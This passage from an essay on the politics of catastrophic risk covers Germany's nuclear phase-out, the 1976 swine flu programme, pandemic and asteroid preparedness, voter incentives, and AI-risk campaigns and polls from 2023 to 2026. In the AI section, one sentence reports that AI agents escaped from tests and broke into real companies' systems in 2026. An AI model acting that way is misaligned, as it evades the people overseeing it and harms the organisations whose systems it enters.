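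The cap is also a subsidy. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated the cost of Fukushima at $330 to $750 billion, 20 to 47 times the American limit. Owners who will not pay for most of the damage have less reason to prevent it, and EBSCO notes complaints that the Act protects them even when they are negligent. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* defends the Act for the industry, saying it guarantees money for victims and gives investors certainty. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. Beyond Nuclear's *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* (2024) objected that the extension had reached a House vote without a public hearing.

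### From Wyhl to the last closures

The German movement began with a local dispute in which the odds of a meltdown were only one concern. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Many of the winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and spoil their grapes. The police cleared the site, but thousands of people took it back a few days later and stayed for months. The utility never built the reactor, and protesters elsewhere copied the occupation.

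Activists from these protests helped found the Greens in 1980. The party entered the federal parliament in March 1983 with 5.6 percent of the vote, helped by the protests against new nuclear missiles. Three years later, fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Germany. In 1998 the Greens joined a government under the Social Democrat Gerhard Schröder. That government agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and parliament wrote the phase-out into law in 2002. The last reactors were to close in about 2022.

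In 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition postponed Germany's nuclear phase-out into the 2030s. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. About 250,000 people protested in the following days and weeks, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Merkel almost immediately suspended the extension and took eight of the 17 reactors offline. The Greens did well enough in the 27 March election in Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl, to lead a state government for the first time. By the end of May the federal government had decided to close the eight reactors for good and the other nine by 2022.

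Merkel, who trained as a physicist, told parliament in June 2011 that people could accept the remaining risk of nuclear power only if they were convinced an accident would never happen. She had been convinced until she saw one happen in a country as advanced as Japan. It was reasonable for her to revise her estimate of the risk after Fukushima, but a third major accident raised the observed worldwide rate by only half, and German reactors were no more dangerous than they had been before it. Her coalition had thought them safe enough to run into the 2030s, so such a small change in the estimated risk does not seem enough to justify closing eight at once.

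Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused an energy crisis, and the German government, which again included the Greens, let the last three reactors run a few months longer. They closed on 15 April 2023.

Austria gave up nuclear power before any of the three accidents. In November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters rejected opening the finished plant at Zwentendorf, a majority of fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. Utilities later built a coal-fired station nearby, so Austria exchanged some of the risk of an accident for air pollution.

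### What the phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors open after Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records from 2010 to 2017, along with data on demand, fuel prices and weather. They used the model to predict how much each plant would generate with the closed reactors still running and without them. They then estimated how much pollution the extra fuel burned had produced and how many deaths that pollution had caused.

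Winters gives the two predictions side by side in *The Unintended Consequences*. The table shows yearly averages. Germany's net imports are negative because it exported more electricity than it imported.

| | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output (TWh) | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal output (TWh) | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) output (TWh) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
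| Gas output (TWh) | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Net imports (TWh) | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Deaths from power-plant pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 | +1,143 |

Coal therefore replaced about 65 percent of the lost nuclear output, and the pollution killed more than 1,100 additional people a year. The researchers put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year. Deaths, valued at $7.9 million each, accounted for $8.7 billion, climate damage for $1.8 billion and more expensive generation for $1.6 billion. They valued the benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, at $0.2 billion.

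The number of deaths is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air monitors instead of reported emissions, they estimated about 540 deaths a year, at a cost of $4.3 billion. They call the two results consistent, but one is twice the other. The lower figure counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably misses some deaths. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that the final version of the study, with data up to 2019, gives a lower cost of €3 to €8 billion a year.

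Even so, the phase-out is hard to justify by the risk of accidents alone. If the Reactor Safety Study's figure applied to the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017, together they would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a core melt each year. To match 1,100 deaths a year from coal, each core melt would have had to kill 2.2 million people. If the true chance was ten times higher, each would still have had to kill 220,000. The World Health Organization has projected up to about 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl.

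Jarvis and colleagues made a similar calculation in money, using the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost. They found that closing the reactors would break even only if Germany otherwise had a 33 percent chance of such an accident over 21 years. At the bottom of the later cost range, the break-even chance falls to roughly 9 percent. One of the higher estimates they cite of the accident risk from the world's reactors implies a chance of about 1 percent for Germany's.

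Other estimates of the deaths include 5,800 in total, from *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, and 24,000, from WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, however, and an earlier edition of its report put the share of lost output replaced by coal at 98 percent, far more than Jarvis and colleagues found.

### The case for the phase-out

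Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany cut its emissions while closing reactors. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that the cuts were largest in electricity, the sector where reactors were closing. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) add that by 2019 total emissions were almost 36 percent below their 1990 level and that coal use had fallen substantially. Both claims are compatible with the study, because emissions can fall and still be higher than they would have been if the reactors had stayed open.

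A better defence of the phase-out is that Germany would not have built so much wind and solar power without it. Energy Transition calls it "revisionist history" to assume that the country could simply have closed coal plants first. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this argument by assuming that the 2011 decision led to an extra 30 TWh of renewable power a year by 2020. Their estimate of the phase-out's cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year.

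But their test covers only the 2011 decision. The movement had been pressing for alternatives since the 1970s, and in 2000 the same coalition that negotiated the first phase-out passed a law guaranteeing good prices for renewable power. If fear of reactors made that law possible, the movement deserves some credit for the coal that renewable power displaced. A model of hourly plant output can't measure that influence. But the movement's earlier influence would be a poor reason to close working reactors after 2011, when the renewable industry already existed.

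Some studies have also exaggerated the cost. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article* argues that a different paper, by Jan Emblemsvåg, adds the subsidies for renewable power to the cost of building and running it. The subsidies are income that pays for those costs, so adding them counts part of the money twice.

Despite the deaths, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a reactor accident is easy to see and to blame on a particular plant, while nobody can tell which deaths a particular chimney's smoke caused. The utilities also had some reason to accept the policy. Their nuclear profits fell by $1.6 billion a year, but the main nuclear companies also owned fossil-fuel plants, which became more profitable.

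### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have moved back toward nuclear power since Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported gas look dangerous. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025, and that August the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new reactors. In January 2026 the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor, at another site, for the first time since the accident. The same month, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's phase-out a serious strategic mistake. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025. A majority voted to restart it in a referendum that August, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

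The war in Ukraine changed how people judged the alternative to nuclear power. It did not make reactors any safer, and it put Europe's largest nuclear plant, in occupied Ukraine, on the front line. In 2011 most Germans compared nuclear power with a future of wind and solar, but coal and gas replaced much of the nuclear power over the next few years. Unlike a movement that opposes one danger, a government has to choose what replaces it, and the Greens were in office when Germany brought coal plants back from reserve in 2022.

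Germany could have reduced both risks by closing its coal plants first and its reactors later. It passed a law to end coal power only in 2020, and that law allows some coal plants to run until 2038, fifteen years after the last reactor closed. Reversing the order now would be hard. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once one of the country's largest nuclear plants.

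## Pandemics and asteroids: preparation without a mass movement

Hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons and reactors, but hardly anyone has marched for vaccine stockpiles or asteroid telescopes. Scientists and officials put pandemics and asteroids on the political agenda, usually helped by a recent scare. Their programmes met little organised opposition but had few defenders outside government once the scare faded.

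### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Richard Krause, who had just become head of the government's infectious disease institute, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that nearly all the cases were mild, with one or two deaths. But scientists thought the virus was a direct descendant of the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans.

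In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate everyone in the country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers against injury claims, so in August Congress made the government liable instead. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, nearly a fifth of the population, in about ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

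Meanwhile, doctors were reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the 1976 vaccine was associated with about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, and 3 to 10 percent of people with the disorder die. At those rates, vaccinating 40 million people would mean about 400 extra cases and 12 to 40 deaths. The government stopped the programme in December.

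Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, had to decide within two weeks of taking office whether to release flu vaccine that the government was still withholding. He asked two Harvard professors to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), found that the experts never gave Ford a figure for the chance of a pandemic, though their private estimates ranged from about 2 to 20 percent.

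Even the lowest of these estimates justified making the vaccine. The 1957 pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans. With a 2 percent chance of a similar pandemic, a vaccination programme that would have prevented half the deaths would have saved 1,000 lives in expectation. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, David Sencer, who had recommended the programme as head of the Center for Disease Control, and his colleague Donald Millar argue that the benefits would have far outweighed the risk of the nerve disorder if the virus had been spreading.

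It is less clear that the government should have started injecting people before the virus spread, rather than stockpiling the vaccine and waiting. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised Ford, still defended his "unyielding position" against stockpiling thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Influenza can cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate its people, so many more might have died if the government had waited. But Neustadt and Fineberg point out that officials decided to make the vaccine and to inject people at the same time, in March, and never set a date to reconsider the injections. By September the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without swine flu, and the chance of a pandemic was much lower than it had seemed in the spring.

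Critics called the programme a fiasco. Califano dismissed Sencer, and public health authorities lost credibility. Ford lost the November election, though most of the news about the nerve disorder came afterwards. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg take for granted that a president should not have been the programme's public face. If the pandemic had come, the same decision would probably have made Ford a hero.

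### From the 2005 plan to COVID-19

Pandemics became a presidential concern again in 2005. A strain of bird flu was killing about half of the people known to have caught it, and President George W. Bush had been reading a history of the 1918 pandemic that summer. Then Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and the slow federal response made it politically dangerous to look unprepared. Katrina was what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves a risk up the agenda.

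On 1 November Bush announced a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mostly to develop faster ways of making vaccine and to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs. Congress approved $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June. The total was about 86 percent of the request, a share that presidents had rarely received when they asked for money for fallout shelters.

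But the supplies needed regular replacement, which was much harder to fund. During a milder influenza pandemic in 2009, the national stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, and the government did not replace most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

The White House's pandemic office did not last either. The Obama administration created it after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and the first Trump administration dissolved it in 2018 and moved its staff to other teams. Congress established a new office by law in 2022, but the second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed.

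In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100. COVID-19 arrived three months later and had killed more than 1.1 million Americans by 2023, at a death rate more than twice Canada's.

The index mostly counted capacities, such as laboratories and written plans. These did not guarantee that political leaders would follow the plans or that the public would trust them. Some of the capacities also failed when the country needed them. In February 2020, a faulty test kit from the government's disease agency kept officials from seeing how far the virus had spread.

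The country did much better at developing vaccines, which had been a priority of the 2005 plan. In 2006 Congress had created an agency to develop emergency drugs and vaccines. The agency kept working with drug companies between emergencies, while the masks sat in warehouses, and it helped pay for several of the COVID-19 vaccines. Americans outside clinical trials first received one in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

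After COVID-19, governments also tried to put preparation into international law. On 20 May 2025, World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a pandemic agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It does not bind anyone yet, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a reprinted WHO statement.

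Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted anonymous access to the sequences (*No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). If nobody knows which companies used a sequence, it is hard to make them share what they developed from it. In September the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they said they would try to finish the annex for the annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

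### Asteroids

Asteroid defence has been much less contentious. In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Four years later, at the urging of Congress, NASA set out to find within ten years 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It reached that goal a few years late and has now found more than 95 percent.

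A 2005 law set NASA the harder goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. An asteroid that size could devastate a region. Astronomers have still found only a little under half of an estimated 25,000. Congress set the deadline without funding the space telescope NASA needed to meet it, and NASA does not plan to launch that telescope, NEO Surveyor, before September 2027.

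Searching for asteroids lowers the estimated risk even if nobody ever deflects one. Suppose an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years and kills a billion people. The expected loss is 2,000 deaths a year. If astronomers find 95 percent of these asteroids and calculate that none will hit in the next century, the expected loss over that century falls to about 100 deaths a year.

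NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. Neither threatened the Earth. Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and NASA had defined success as changing that time by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface made the push several times stronger than the spacecraft's momentum alone would have produced.

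Even so, the impact changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. A similar push to an asteroid orbiting the Sun would shift its position by roughly 2,500 kilometres over ten years, less than half the Earth's radius. A real defence might therefore need several spacecraft or decades of warning.

The warning system had its first serious test with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that astronomers discovered in December 2024. It had a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 with enough energy to destroy a city. The odds passed 1 percent in January 2025, peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to about 0.004 percent within a week.

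The odds rose before they fell because of how astronomers calculate them. Early observations leave a long, narrow strip of places where the asteroid might be on the day of a possible impact. The chance of impact is roughly the Earth's width divided by the length of the strip. A strip 400,000 kilometres long gives about 3 percent. Better observations shorten the strip, so the odds rise as long as the Earth is still inside it. Once the Earth falls outside it, the odds drop to almost nothing.

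Unlike the officials who ran the swine flu programme, space agencies and astronomers had agreed in advance what to do at each level of risk. When the odds of an impact passed 1 percent, the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, and a group of space agencies began to discuss possible missions. Astronomers also got emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody had to decide during the scare whether a 1 percent risk called for action, and officials could lower the alarm as easily as they had raised it.

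Asteroid defence was also easier because experts could calculate the odds of an impact and check them against new observations, so there was little to argue about. It was cheap, too, with the DART mission costing about $325 million, less than 5 percent of what Bush requested for pandemic preparation. No industry profits from asteroid impacts, and looking for asteroids does not require anyone to change how they live.

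Deflecting an asteroid could be much more divisive. The possible impact points for 2024 YR4 stretched from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. Too weak a push could have moved the impact from one country to another, and governments might have disagreed about whether to risk it.

### Do voters reward preparation?

Asteroid defence could survive without much public support because it was so cheap. Larger programmes usually need politicians willing to fund them year after year, but a well-known study suggests that voters give politicians little reason to do so.

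Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across America's 3,141 counties. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation for farmers who had lost their crops, while preparedness included flood control and emergency planning. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

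Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 a person raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain, even when a president started and finished a project within one term. The estimates are precise enough that voters are unlikely to have rewarded preparedness even a sixth as much as a similar increase in relief.

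Changes in federal spending were consistent with these incentives. The table shows spending per person, in 2008 dollars, over the three years before each election. It leaves out grants to fire departments, most of which were meant to address terrorism after 2001.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
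| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevented. Counties that spent 1 percent more on preparedness over two presidential terms had about 0.105 percent less disaster damage in the next term. Nationally, that meant spending an extra $6.7 million to avoid $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Flood walls and similar projects last longer than one term, so the researchers added the later benefits, discounted for interest and wear, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

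That figure is quite uncertain. Its statistical margin of error alone runs from roughly $3 to $27, and governments probably do the most useful projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. Still, preparedness would be worth paying for even at the bottom of that range.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did. Hardly any preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether people dislike preparation or simply notice money paid to them. These results suggest a narrower conclusion than the paper's own, that "voters seem interested only in the cure".

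For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They found that 69 percent wanted the government to prioritize disaster prevention over relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. Even among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government, most favored prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, found a similar preference.

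The researchers also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Increasing prevention spending gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as increasing relief spending. In real votes between 1990 and 2022, voters approved about 82 percent of the disaster prevention measures that legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot. There were only 11 prevention measures, which is enough to show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention but too few to show that they especially like it.

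These findings may be compatible with the 2009 study, because the survey told people exactly what the governor had done, while real voters seldom hear about a flood wall that held. Gilens and colleagues suggest that lack of information explains the difference, which seems plausible. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials are wrong to assume voters will not reward prevention. That claim goes further than the evidence, unless officials can get voters to notice what they did.

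Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports survey data from American state legislators and the public, and finds that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to the paper, legislators fail to use this support.

Doubts about whether preparation works may also matter. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods occur almost every year. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament with different flood policies. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparations had reduced the damage, they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness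 after seeing several examples of it working.

Voters hardly ever see whether preparations for a rare catastrophe work. People in southern Malawi can see within a year or two whether a drainage channel works, but an American voter might wait decades to find out whether a pandemic plan does. The money looks wasted if the catastrophe never comes, and if it comes and the preparations work, nobody can see how much damage they prevented. Relief is much easier to judge because people know what they received.

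Voters may have a sensible reason to be suspicious of prevention spending. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model elections in which voters cannot see politicians' motives. Hartmann explains that a corrupt politician in this model can profit from prevention spending whether or not the public needs it. Voters who cannot tell how likely a disaster is may therefore take a large prevention budget as a sign of corruption. They re-elect leaders who they know spend too little. Hartmann found no evidence that worries about corruption explained the doubts in Malawi, so the model may fit some places better than others.

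A disaster can make people value preparation for a while. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, so the real decline was probably smaller, but it was still steep for a city that had recently flooded.

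Visible local projects may do better with voters. In the late 1990s the federal government's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in these places than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

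## Parties and campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to 2026

As with asteroids, experts were the first to raise catastrophic AI risk, and they mostly addressed companies and governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. That May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed it, but their companies kept training more powerful models.

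By November 2026, AI was an issue in American congressional elections, and two rival funding networks had spent more than $110 million to influence what Congress would do about it.

### From letters to street protests

The British government responded quickly to the experts, holding a summit in November 2023 at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but its first legislative programme included no bill to introduce them.

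Protest groups wanted much more. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to campaign for an international halt to the most powerful systems until somebody knows how to make them safe. Another group, Stop the AI Race, asks company heads to promise that they will pause if all their competitors do. Like the nuclear freeze, this does not require anyone to stop alone. That makes the promise easier to give, but a company doesn't have to act on it until every rival has made it too.

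The protests have been small. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Common Dreams reported that campaigners also held a March Against AI Extinction in London that November.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

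Campaigners disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would take up data centres and child safety and forget about extinction. He also thinks it could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape what it does.

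According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A campaign about extinction alone would therefore probably stay small, as McCoy expects, but a larger, broader campaign would have little reason to keep talking about extinction, as Leicht fears.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the people most closely associated with the fear of extinction from AI, have moved towards McCoy's view. They had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, but in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. On 29 April, Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the Capitol and called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every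 mental task.

### September 2026

The issue became much more prominent in September, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real companies' systems. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic because he believed it was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on keeping AI systems in line with human aims, said Coxon was right and put the odds of such a catastrophe above 10 percent (The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*).

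On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted companies to cooperate voluntarily and governments to regulate them. Otherwise, he warned, the world risked mass economic disruption, devastating cyber and biological attacks, and losing control of AI. Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies supported the idea.

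This support is some evidence that people inside the companies are really worried, since a slowdown could cost them money. But Amodei was calling for a collective slowdown, so agreeing with him did not oblige anyone to slow down first. When Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, similarly pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

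Three days after the essay, Sanders shared the stage at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Steve Bannon, a right-wing former adviser to President Trump. Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making almost all the decisions about AI, with virtually no public input. The magazine *The American Conservative* argued that conservatives had their own reasons to worry, because they distrust rapid change and few things would change society faster than AI.

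That month Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would pause advanced AI until the federal government had safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

### The case against slowing down

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. In further posts he called AI risk a "HOAX" pushed by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Several of his supporters blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning and that funded much of the early research on AI safety.

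The administration mainly argued that the United States had to beat China. This is a better argument than the claim that the risk is a hoax, but the two claims are hard to reconcile, because AI powerful enough to decide a contest between the two countries is probably also powerful enough to do enormous damage when something goes wrong.

Suppose the American and Chinese programmes each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent. If only the Americans stopped, it would fall by nearly half, to 5 percent. But the United States would give up its lead, and the benefit would shrink if China sped up or took less care. An agreement would avoid most of these problems, provided each side could check that the other was keeping it.

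Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says that China is also concerned about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on international policy. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Their talks are encouraging but weak evidence that the two countries will reach an agreement, since American and Soviet negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed.

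Other critics think the public is in a moral panic. A columnist at PJ Media, a conservative site, compared the fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and called a complete shutdown of AI development suicidal, though he accepted that some specific rules were necessary. His main evidence was how suddenly opinion had changed. A poll in December 2025 found Americans about equally divided over data centres, but by the following September most thought AI could destroy humanity.

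But these polls asked about different things. In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov, 53 percent of respondents had already said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, Android Central reported, so most of the fear predated the September warnings. Calling the fear a panic also doesn't show that it is wrong, because people change their minds quickly when they see new evidence too.

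The same columnist suspected Musk of wanting rules that would hold back his competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford safety tests and lawyers that would ruin a small one, but it is harder to apply to the industry as a whole. Anthropic may favour rules that would suit it, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given millions to a network that opposes strict rules, and he would have little reason to do so if he expected them to protect OpenAI.

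On the left, people worry at least as much about who controls AI as about AI causing a catastrophe. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that AI gives states more power to spy on people and employers more power over workers, and that even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the hands of a dictator. It also takes the risk of extinction seriously. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, doesn't take that risk seriously. She thinks there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger comes from "technofascists".

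Many people outside the left also worry about AI's effect on jobs. In a Gallup (2026) survey, 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

### Is the risk small?

Many people who study AI would disagree that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Hubinger's estimate is above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their median answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

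Forecasters have generally given lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. These estimates are now several years old, and the superforecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. That is a reason to trust their low figure less, though it does not prove they were wrong about extinction.

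Some of the disagreement may be about timing, because people often give a percentage without a date. A 10 percent chance is about 2.6 percent a year if it covers four years, but about 0.35 percent a year if it covers thirty. The lower figure is within the usual range of estimates for a very large nuclear war.

Even the superforecasters' figure implies a large expected loss. A 0.38 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, or roughly 390,000 a year until 2100. The experts' median estimate for nuclear war implied about 24,000 expected deaths a year, although that calculation counted only 10 million deaths per war.

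Whether this justifies a pause depends on what the world would lose by waiting. Supporters of rapid development expect AI to help cure diseases and end scarcity. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. To offset those deaths, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points, or about a fiftieth of the superforecasters' estimate.

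A well-used year might achieve that, even if the risk is as low as the superforecasters think. Opponents of a pause therefore need to argue that the benefits of AI would be much larger, that the year would be wasted, or that the risk is close to zero. Because the estimates are so disputed, the calculation can show only what people would have to believe to support or oppose a pause.

### What the public told pollsters

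The best-known poll came out in the middle of the September debate. Public First, a London research firm unrelated to the American political group of the same name, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

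Politico summarized this as 63 percent of Americans thinking AI could destroy humanity one day. That is a loose description, because somebody who sees a very small risk also thinks it could happen. "Moderate" is vague too, since one person might use it for a 1 percent chance and another for 30 percent.

Differences in wording may explain much of the variation between polls.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
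|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Whether AI will make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | A possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

Quinnipiac's figure is the highest, probably because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Its respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

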